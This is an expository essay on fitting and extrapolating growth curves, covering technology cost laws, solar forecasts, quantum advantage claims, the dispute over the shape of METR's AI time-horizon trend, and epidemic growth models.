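The economist William Nordhaus concluded in 2007 that the record of computing looks like joined exponentials, with a major break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues could not use the data to rule out such breaks, but they disliked joined exponentials as a forecasting tool, because a model that allows one change of trend gives no reason to rule out another. They also quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They therefore used a computer to locate the break, although they still had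 to decide that there would be exactly one.

Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, argue that companies sustain exponential growth by moving to a new technology when the current one reaches diminishing returns. If each technology follows an S-curve and the next arrives in time with about the same growth rate, their combined record is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. It bends upwards if successive technologies improve faster or arrive sooner. A forecast from the combined record depends on when the next technology will arrive, which is hard to predict from the record of the current one.

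Nagy and colleagues kept only record holders, the readings that beat all earlier ones. This avoids having to track every product on the market, but the best of many machines tends to beat the best of a few. If performance varies between machines with σ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 will typically be about 2.3 times as fast as the best of ten. Growth in a market from ten designs to 1,000 would therefore add only a little more than one doubling to the record performance. That is far too little to explain the bend in a century of computing data, but it could matter a great deal in a short series with few doublings.

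The choice of which types of machine to include can distort the curve more. A mechanical calculator needed a person to enter each number, while an electronic computer ran a stored program, so the rate for the older machine depends on whether the chart includes the operator's time and wages. Leaving them out raises the early points and may flatten the bend. Within the electronic era, moving from mainframes to personal computers and then to graphics cards changes the kind of computing $1,000 buys as well as the amount. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but a forecaster should make them before looking at the curve.

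### Back-tests across many technologies

A curve that fits a century of computing data well may still forecast badly, and computing may be an unusual technology. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Minh Bui and Jessika Trancik addressed both problems in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics, and tested each candidate law's forecasts against the later years of every record.

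"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six laws for how the cost of a technology falls. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, costs fall as a power of cumulative production, so each doubling of the total ever made cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. Goddard's law uses annual production instead. The other three were a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, a combination of Wright's and Moore's, and a version of Wright's with a delay.

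Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate, probably because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), and cost falls as x^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out decades earlier. The two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its usual rate, so data from steady growth cannot show which law is the better description.

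The forecasting error, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, grew faster than linearly with the forecasting distance. Its square root rose linearly, by about 0.025 a year.

None of the six laws was hyperbolic or double-exponential in time, so the study cannot show whether such a curve would have forecast better. Simple laws with constant parameters did forecast well enough to be useful over the length of these records, most of which are far shorter than the series from the 2011 study.

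Farmer and François Lafond took Moore's law further in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a shock that has a permanent effect. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, and the forecaster has estimated the average from m yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

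K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Part of the forecast error comes from future shocks. The rest comes from error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats in every year of the forecast. Future shocks contribute more when the forecast is shorter than the record. When the forecast is longer, the trend error dominates, and the typical forecast error grows almost in proportion to the length of the forecast.

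The table shows the factor by which a forecast is typically too high or too low when shocks are about 10 per cent a year (K = 0.1).

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

Farmer and Lafond tested a version of this formula on forecasts made from short windows of past data. They allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year's change, which makes the long-range errors larger than those in the table. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use past errors from dozens of technologies to estimate the likely error for a new one.

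These errors arise even when growth is exponential. The formula does not account for the chance that the average rate will change, as it did for chips after 1975, so its ranges are too narrow for anyone unsure of the curve's shape as well as its slope.

### Solar power

Forecasters can also choose a curve that grows too slowly. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a scenario in which this reached 244 gigawatts in 2030, an average increase of about 10.5 gigawatts a year. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, fourteen years earlier than in the scenario.

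The International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly underestimated growth in solar capacity. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra became known for a chart that compares successive IEA scenarios with actual additions. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and then kept annual additions roughly flat, which implies linear growth in total capacity, while actual additions kept climbing. In 2023 the IEA's scenario based on stated policies had the world installing about 500 gigawatts in 2030. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted about 597 gigawatts of additions in 2024 alone. Organisations count capacity in different ways, but that can't explain why additions passed the 2030 figure by 2024.

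The IEA says its scenarios show what would follow from a given set of policies and are not forecasts, and that governments later adopted stronger policies. This is a reasonable defence of any single edition, since German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy did much to expand the market. It is less convincing for a long series of editions that missed in the same direction. Panels also became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and a scenario can include that effect without assuming any new policy. Investors and governments also used the scenarios as forecasts.

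Other modellers made a similar mistake about costs. In a 2022 article in *Joule*, Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer examined 2,905 projections from energy and climate models. On average, the projected cost of solar systems fell by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection had it falling by less than 6 per cent a year. The actual cost fell by about 15 per cent a year. After ten years, a $1,000 system would cost about $770 at the average projected rate and about $200 at the actual rate.

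The IEA's line was far too low, but an exponential fitted to the growth from 2009 to 2016 would have overestimated capacity at the end of 2024 nearly threefold. Capacity grew about 13-fold over those seven years, to roughly 300 gigawatts, doubling every 1.9 years. At that pace it would have reached about 5,700 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The actual total was a little over 2,000 because the doubling time had lengthened to nearly three years, even though annual additions set new records for most of the period.

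### Neven's law

In May 2019 Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, told a symposium that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a double-exponential rate. Quanta Magazine reported the claim in June under the name Neven's law. In December 2018, Google's researchers could reproduce a calculation from their best quantum processor on a laptop. In January they needed a powerful desktop computer to reproduce the calculation from an improved processor, and by February they had to request time on Google's large server network.

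Neven combined two exponentials. The first was the improvement of the quantum processors, as lower error rates allowed larger machines. The second was the growth in the work an ordinary computer must do to simulate those machines by brute force. A full description of n qubits, the units in which a quantum computer stores information, generally requires 2^n numbers, so each added qubit roughly doubles that work.

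The second exponential comes from measuring progress as 2^n. If n grows exponentially, 2^n grows double-exponentially, so the machines themselves need not be improving at an accelerating percentage rate.

In October 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor, with 53 working qubits, had completed a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. Its Willow processor, announced in December 2024, has 105. The number of qubits, n, doubled in about five years, while 2^n rose by a factor of 4.5 × 10¹⁵. IBM built a processor with more than 1,100 qubits in 2023, but qubit count alone is a poor measure of progress because error rates determine how long a calculation can run. Willow also has lower error rates than Sycamore.

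The comparison with ordinary computers is also weak because programmers keep finding better methods for them. Google estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years for Sycamore's task. IBM soon replied that two and a half days would be enough in principle, and in 2022 a Chinese team reported completing the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. Google later estimated 10²⁵ years for Willow's harder task. The estimated advantage grew by a factor of 10²¹ between Google's two announcements, but by the second one, the time for Sycamore's task had already fallen from 10,000 years to hours.

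## The dispute over the shape of AI progress

Forecasters of AI choose among the same curves as forecasters of computing power, but they have a much shorter record. Much of their argument concerns one chart from METR, a research non-profit. The chart shows the length of the software tasks that leading AI models can complete. It starts in 2019, and by the end of 2025 it included about 15 frontier models, meaning the most capable models at the time of their release. Analysts have drawn an exponential, an S-curve already past its inflection point and several accelerating curves through nearly the same points.

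### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with about 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies.

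METR timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success, p, falls as the task length, t, increases:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives β, the steepness of the fall, and h, the horizon, which is the value of t at which p is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes, so its β was about 1. The same curve gives it a one-in-five chance on a four-hour task. The curve is logistic, but it describes how success falls with task length at a single date, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress will level off.

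In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in February 2019 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the March 2025 fit, it doubled every 212 days (95 per cent confidence interval 171 to 249 days). Individual models' horizons are less certain than this slope, because much of their error is shared across models. If the tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without changing its slope.

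Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR does not use release dates when it estimates the horizons. The straight line on the logarithmic axis is therefore an empirical finding, since nothing in the method forces the trend to be exponential.

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with other curves. A straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly, while the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96. With only 11 frontier models, they chose not to fit curves with more parameters. They noted that a double exponential can match an exponential arbitrarily closely, so it can hardly fit worse. The early part of an S-shaped logistic curve also looks exponential, and without signs of levelling off "it is essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The exponential was the simplest curve that fitted well,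 but METR had not tested it against an S-curve.

### A fitted plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to data from 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The paper describes METR's appendix as placing the inflection point far in the future, but the appendix makes no such estimate.

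The curve's ceiling is unstated, but a refit to METR's published horizons for the same models gives about 200 minutes. The longest horizon in the data was 162 minutes, so on this curve progress had already reached about four fifths of its limit.

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error. The last column of the table is its square root, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
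|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but it is the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-component curves maximise the probability of the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The two-component exponential in the last row becomes METR's exponential when its second component contributes nothing, so it could have had an error about as low as METR's. Its error was instead eight times as large, and the difference must come from the fitting method.

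The first five years of data, which are most of the record, also hardly affect a fit to raw minutes. The first six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o in May 2024, all had horizons below ten minutes, so a curve that put them all at zero would add only about 12 to the mean squared error. The refitted sigmoid initially doubles about every three months, and extending it back to February 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a millisecond instead of two seconds.

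METR's measurement errors are also closer to a constant percentage than to a constant number of minutes, so a logarithmic scale suits them better. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR by Thomas Kwa, puts the usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction. A fit that typically misses horizons of two hours or more by only five minutes is therefore far closer than the accuracy of the measurements warrants, even allowing for the errors that the models share.

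The sigmoid did reflect a slow stretch at the end of the data. From OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, the frontier horizon less than doubled, which was slower than METR's trend. Even a short stretch like this is enough to produce an early inflection point, as in the simulated epidemic of Sandberg and colleagues, where the fitted inflection point was repeatedly close to the date of the forecast.

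### Two components and a theorem

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which has a reason behind it. They split a model's horizon into a base ability, which comes from larger models and more data, and reasoning, which comes from training models to work through a problem in steps before they answer:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term applies only to models with reasoning training, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. When both components are sigmoids, the base component has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component has its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. On this account, reasoning training arrived just as growth in the base ability was starting to slow, and it kept the trend going.

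A theorem supports the general idea. Take k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Before x = 0, f grows like e^(kx), to within a factor of five. Between x = 0 and the last inflection point, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), whose logarithm is a parabola that bends downwards. After the last inflection point, f lies between ¼ and 1, so it has levelled off.

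On a logarithmic axis, the slope of each sigmoid is close to 1 well before its inflection point and close to 0 well after it. The slope of the product is the sum of these slopes, so with three widely spaced sigmoids it is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then 0. The growth rate of such a product can only fall, however many sigmoids it contains. Staggered S-curves can therefore postpone a plateau for a long time, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, which the theorem's curve cannot reproduce. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can reproduce this because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

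They claim in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, but in the body of the paper they call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their aim as showing how fragile the existing forecasts are. They acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. They also leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, a question they say only knowledge of the field can answer.

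### What METR measured afterwards

New measurements soon cast doubt on the single sigmoid. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the curve's ceiling of 200 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this estimate alone proves little. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a few months later, and Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR, puts its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

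In the meantime METR had enlarged its set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 137 to 214 minutes. If the sigmoid's ceiling rose in proportion, it would be about five hours on the new tasks. The lowest of Barry's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 is also about five hours, so one could still have defended the sigmoid in March by relying on that estimate. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, which can't reasonably be reconciled with that ceiling.

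The two-component model's values were also too low, because it followed METR's slower exponential. Its predicted plateau is harder to judge because it was due after about July 2026, and METR's chart had ended by then.

METR's original exponential did no better. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubling every 212 days, it predicts a time horizon of about 3 hours at Opus 4.6's release date, almost the same as the sigmoid. With a doubling time of 131 days, the prediction is 6 hours, and with 89 days it is nearly 15. The later models are therefore evidence against both a plateau at 200 minutes and steady seven-month doubling, but several faster curves remain possible.

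### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) compared four such curves on METR's results for individual tasks, with models up to GPT-5.2. It used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of its length, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

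Moss then modelled ability as a function of release date, trying four curve shapes. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of task length, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The dates below are posterior means (averages after taking the data into account), with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets. The 125-year task is a threshold from the AI Futures group's forecasts of automated coding.

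| Ability over time | One-month task at 50 per cent | 125-year task at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

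The four shapes fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about six points, and they are almost equally well calibrated. But one forecasts that AI will reach the 125-year task in 2029, another forecasts 2032, and a third practically rules it out. Better scores of this kind would do little to show which shape is right, since they mostly test interpolation.

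The power law can either speed up or slow down, and Moss found no support for the version that slows down. But his data began only around the time progress picked up. He also warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact.

One of the METR staff who replied under the post pointed out that METR had data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves with the older models included. The scores were even closer than before, within about three points of each other, but the older models added a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

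The replies also corrected Moss's claim that METR's horizons at 80 per cent success are ten times too long. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including hard ones, but Moss had assumed that its figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. He withdrew that part of the argument. A statistician who works with METR had built his own Bayesian model, which gave 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss's figures were so low because they mixed tasks that people had completed under timed conditions with tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated.

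Moss put the horizon of the latest model in the data at about 5 minutes, and METR put it at 42. Even a tenfold error in the level would move every milestone by only about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, as Moss estimates under the linear shape. The choice between the linear and quadratic shapes moves the date for the 125-year task by two and a half years.

### Whether a hyperbola fits

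There is a simple argument that the horizon must eventually follow a curve with a vertical asymptote. An AI system that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have no longest task at that rate, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues accept this and conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential. The argument does not show when this would happen, or that the horizon is already visibly approaching the asymptote.

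Moss also tried a curve of this kind. His estimate for the date of the singularity hardly moved from his prior, which means the data contained almost no information about that date.

METR's rejection of a hyperbola in 2025 does not necessarily rule out hyperbolic growth, because hyperbolas vary greatly in shape. Their general form is C/(T − t)^p, where T is the date of the asymptote. The horizon rose 1,770-fold between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If p = 1, the time remaining until T must shrink by the same factor, so a curve through both points would reach infinity about 30 hours after the second. No record of gradual growth can fit such a curve. Larger values of p give more gradual curves, and p = 10 corresponds to r = 1.1 in the power rule dA/dt = kA^r.

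The next table shows curves that pass exactly through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with each curve's values for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. METR measured time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | Asymptote | GPT-4, March 2023 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | 5.3 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Hyperbola, p = 20 | Mid-2038 | 3.8 minutes | 4.3 hours |
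| Hyperbola, p = 10 | Mid-2030 | 2.7 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| Hyperbola, p = 5 | November 2026 | 1.4 minutes | 50 hours |

The hyperbola with p = 10 is within a factor of two of both measurements, while the exponential misses Opus 4.6 by a factor of nearly four. This favors the hyperbola, but an exponential that speeds up once, in 2024, can fit them as well without any asymptote. The hyperbola's asymptote also moves by eight years between p = 10 and p = 20, although the two curves differ by less than a factor of 1.6 at both models. This is why Moss's date did not move from his prior.

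### A bend or a break in 2024

Nearly everyone who has fitted the record agrees that the doubling time has shortened. METR's January 2026 update put it at 196 days for 2019–2025, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 95 per cent intervals of 162 to 223 days for 2019–2025 and 107 to 161 days from 2023 onwards, which do not quite overlap. Kwa and colleagues reported in a later version of their paper that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

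The steepening is large enough to detect. The record covers about 14 doublings up to Opus 4.6. With 15 independent readings and a typical error of σ = 0.5, there is an even chance of detecting a bend if the growth rate about doubles over the record, and it seems to have at least doubled.

It is much harder to tell whether the rate rose gradually or jumped. Suppose a horizon doubles every eight months for five years and then every four months for two. A parabola on a logarithmic axis can match this record at the start, midpoint and end. Between those points, the two curves differ by at most a factor of 1.9, which is within METR's usual error for one model. Five years after the data end, the parabola gives a horizon four times as long as continued four-month doubling would, and it is still getting steeper.

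Starting the fit at later and later dates can help distinguish smooth acceleration from a single break in the trend. Under smooth acceleration, the doubling time keeps getting shorter as the start date moves forward, whereas with a single break it stops changing once the start date is past the break. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later, the time horizon rose 12-fold, or one doubling every 96 days. This is no faster than METR's 89 days for the period since 2024, which favours a break. But the 96-day figure is based on two models, and it would be 121 days using Barry's estimate for Opus 4.6 of 7 hours 11 minutes, which excludes the publicly available tasks.

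The figures for 2024 alone are just as fragile. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time for that year's models at 104 days in the first version of their paper and 143 days in the later version. In his January note, Kwa also relays a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR had overestimated those lengths by a factor of two, the 96-day doubling time would become about 133 days.

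The arrival of reasoning models would naturally explain a break in the trend, and Moss places the break at around the time of o1. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act over many steps might raise the growth rate permanently, or might give a single boost that fades once developers have made the easy gains, and the points on the chart look the same in either case.

### The choice of measure

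Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Since September 2024 it has risen almost linearly, by roughly 14 points a year. METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same period.

The two results are compatible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while METR's horizon doubled almost six times, which is about four points per doubling. The index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* similarly suggests treating the length of a task as the exponential of an Elo rating. Steady gains in rating then appear as exponential growth in task length, as with Ord's chess programs.

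The change in 2024 appears in both measures. Epoch found that its best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. This supports the view that the change extended beyond METR's tasks, although both measures cover many of the same models.

Time horizons are measured in units people understand, but equal multiples of a horizon need not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and the curve is close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

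Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted left-out results better than METR's, mostly because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The acceleration in METR's chart did not come from models crossing the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen a model's horizon, because METR's straight-line assumption had averaged that stretch out. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability on a scale that does not depend on human time, it also accelerated, and after rescaling it matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

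A different reference point can change the curve completely. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to using a fixed success rate of 50 or 80 per cent, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. It proposes comparing AI with human reliability at each task length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a measure of this kind to reach the figure in its title, which is about 845,000 years.

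Such a number can come from an ordinary improvement. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time task length doubles, both for people and for an AI model. The model leads by 2 units on one-minute tasks, but loses 0.2 units more than people do with each doubling. Its lead disappears after ten doublings, when tasks take 17 hours. If the extra loss is 0.1 units, the lead disappears after twenty doublings, when tasks take two years. If it is 0.05, tasks must take about two million years. When the extra loss reaches zero, the model's horizon relative to people becomes infinite, even if its reliability has improved only a little. A vertical asymptote on this measure would be real, but it would mark the date when AI's log-odds of success stop falling faster than people's as tasks get longer, which doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

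### Readings at the edge of the task suite

METR measures the most recent models least well, even though they matter most for the shape of the curve. Its suite now has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to the statistician who replied to Moss, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. Barry calculated how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently.

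| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving a model more successes surprisingly shortens its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to fall gently, because a steep curve would make those failures almost impossible. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain it, the gentle curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the failures lets the curve fall steeply through the longer tasks, where the model does worse.

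Most of the fall in the private-task row comes from a few public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of its attempts at four of them, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry sees the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

The correction for task lengths deals with a selection effect. Barry estimates that one timed attempt is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an untimed estimate within a factor of four. The tasks labelled longest are therefore likely to include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, so models that complete them get too long a horizon. Barry's correction is very uncertain because he adds artificial noise to the data, measures the effect and extrapolates back to zero noise.

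Having models attempt each task more often would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83 per cent. Single attempts at eight different long tasks therefore give much more information than eight attempts at one, but long tasks are expensive to make and to time.

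The estimates in the table span a factor of 2.2, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. That spread would be tolerable in the middle of the record, but at the end it has a much larger effect on the estimated curvature, as the first and last readings of the sea-level records did. The errors also tend to be in one direction. Barry found that noise in task lengths made little difference to 50 per cent horizons before Opus 4.5, but his correction shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third. An error that lengthens only the latest horizons adds upward curvature to the chart.

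Leaving out the least reliable measurements creates the opposite problem, making growth appear to slow at the end. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule by omitting models above that limit when it refits the trend. Suppose two models each have a true horizon of 16 hours, but METR measures 12 hours for one and 21 for the other. The rule keeps the 12 and drops the 21. The paper's uncertainty bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times and do not account for the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of error.

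METR's chart ended with Mythos in May 2026, so it has no points from the months when a smooth acceleration would begin to diverge from a break in the trend. Longer tasks would extend the chart, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of task length beyond the present range. If difficulty rose more slowly again between, say, one week and one month, horizons would rise sharply with little change in ability, and if it rose faster, they would stall. Either would look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

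## Choosing a curve by reasoning about causes

When two curves fit the data about equally well, the data barely change the odds between them. A theory of what drives the growth can shift those odds. For example, someone who knows that a disease passes from person to person has a reason to expect exponential growth before seeing any case counts. But the theory needs evidence other than the curve it explains, because without it the theory is only a guess written as an equation.

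Scientists understand the causes of growth well for epidemics, less well for human populations and poorly for technology.

### Epidemics

In the simplest theory of an epidemic, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and each infected person infects an average of R₀ others while nearly everybody is still susceptible. If R₀ is 2, new cases double every generation, the time from one person's infection to the infections they cause. As more people become immune, each case leads to fewer new ones. Once the average falls below one, the number of infected people peaks and declines. The theory therefore predicts exponential growth at first and a peak later, even though early counts show no sign of the peak.

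Many real outbreaks start more slowly than this. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, fitted the first three to five generations of 20 outbreaks with the rule

dC/dt = rC^p

where C is the total number of cases so far, r sets the pace and p lies between 0 and 1. This is the power rule again, so growth is exponential when p is 1 and slower when p is lower. The estimates of p averaged 0.61. They ranged from 0.14 for Ebola in the Bomi district of Liberia to 0.98 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco.

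Contagion still drives these outbreaks, but people do not mix at random. Someone with Ebola mostly infects family members and carers, who share many of the same contacts, so there are soon few people nearby left to infect. People also change their behaviour once they hear of an outbreak. Influenza spreads through the air and reaches strangers more easily, which may be why it came closest to the simple theory.

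Estimates for single outbreaks are often too uncertain to determine the shape of the curve. In Guéckédou in Guinea, where the West African Ebola epidemic probably began, p was 0.71 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.31 to 1. The fits also restricted p to values no higher than 1, so errors in the counts could lower the estimate for a truly exponential outbreak but not raise it. This limit may explain some of the shortfall from 1, but not all of it, because the interval for Montserrado, the county that includes Liberia's capital, was entirely below 1, at 0.46 to 0.77.

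The West African epidemic as a whole looked exponential at first. Viboud and colleagues explain that it consisted of local outbreaks that began at different times, each growing more slowly than an exponential for at least three generations.

A small departure from exponential growth can spoil a forecast within weeks. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated outbreaks with p just below 1. Each outbreak started from one case, with r = 0.4 per day and a generation of five days. They fitted an exponential to the first three generations and used it to forecast the next three. The table shows a simplified version without random variation, with the exponential drawn exactly through the totals on days 0 and 15.

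| p | Total on day 15 | Total on day 30 | Exponential forecast for day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 163,000 | 163,000 |
| 0.96 | 217 | 18,100 | 46,900 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 2,660 | 12,100 |

With p = 0.96, the true total is at most 16 per cent above the exponential during the first 15 days. The gap is widest around day 7, when there have been only about 15 cases, so random variation could easily hide it. By day 30 the exponential forecast is 2.6 times too high.

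The peak is harder to forecast than the start. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, extended the standard theory to include a lockdown that some people leave again, either because they have essential jobs or because they ignore the rules. If f is the share of susceptible people outside confinement once the lockdown has settled down, the number of infected people grows at the rate

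(R₀f − 1) × m

where m is the rate at which infected people recover or die. A lockdown ends the growth only if it brings R₀f below 1. Otherwise it slows the epidemic, which then continues exponentially with a longer doubling time until the disease runs out of people to infect.

On a logarithmic axis, the curve of case counts bends downwards both when lockdown slows an epidemic's growth and when the epidemic nears its peak. In one simulated epidemic, based on fits to Spanish data, lockdown lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 days to about a month. Over a few weeks, this slower growth would look much like the approach to a peak, but the share of people outside confinement would have to halve before the epidemic began to shrink.

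Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's covid-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. They estimated a 26 per cent chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak and a 74 per cent chance that they would only slow growth. The next day, the government closed all non-essential businesses, and the number of active cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast had assumed unchanged measures, so this peak does not prove it wrong, but it shows how much the timing depended on a political decision that nobody could have predicted from the case counts.

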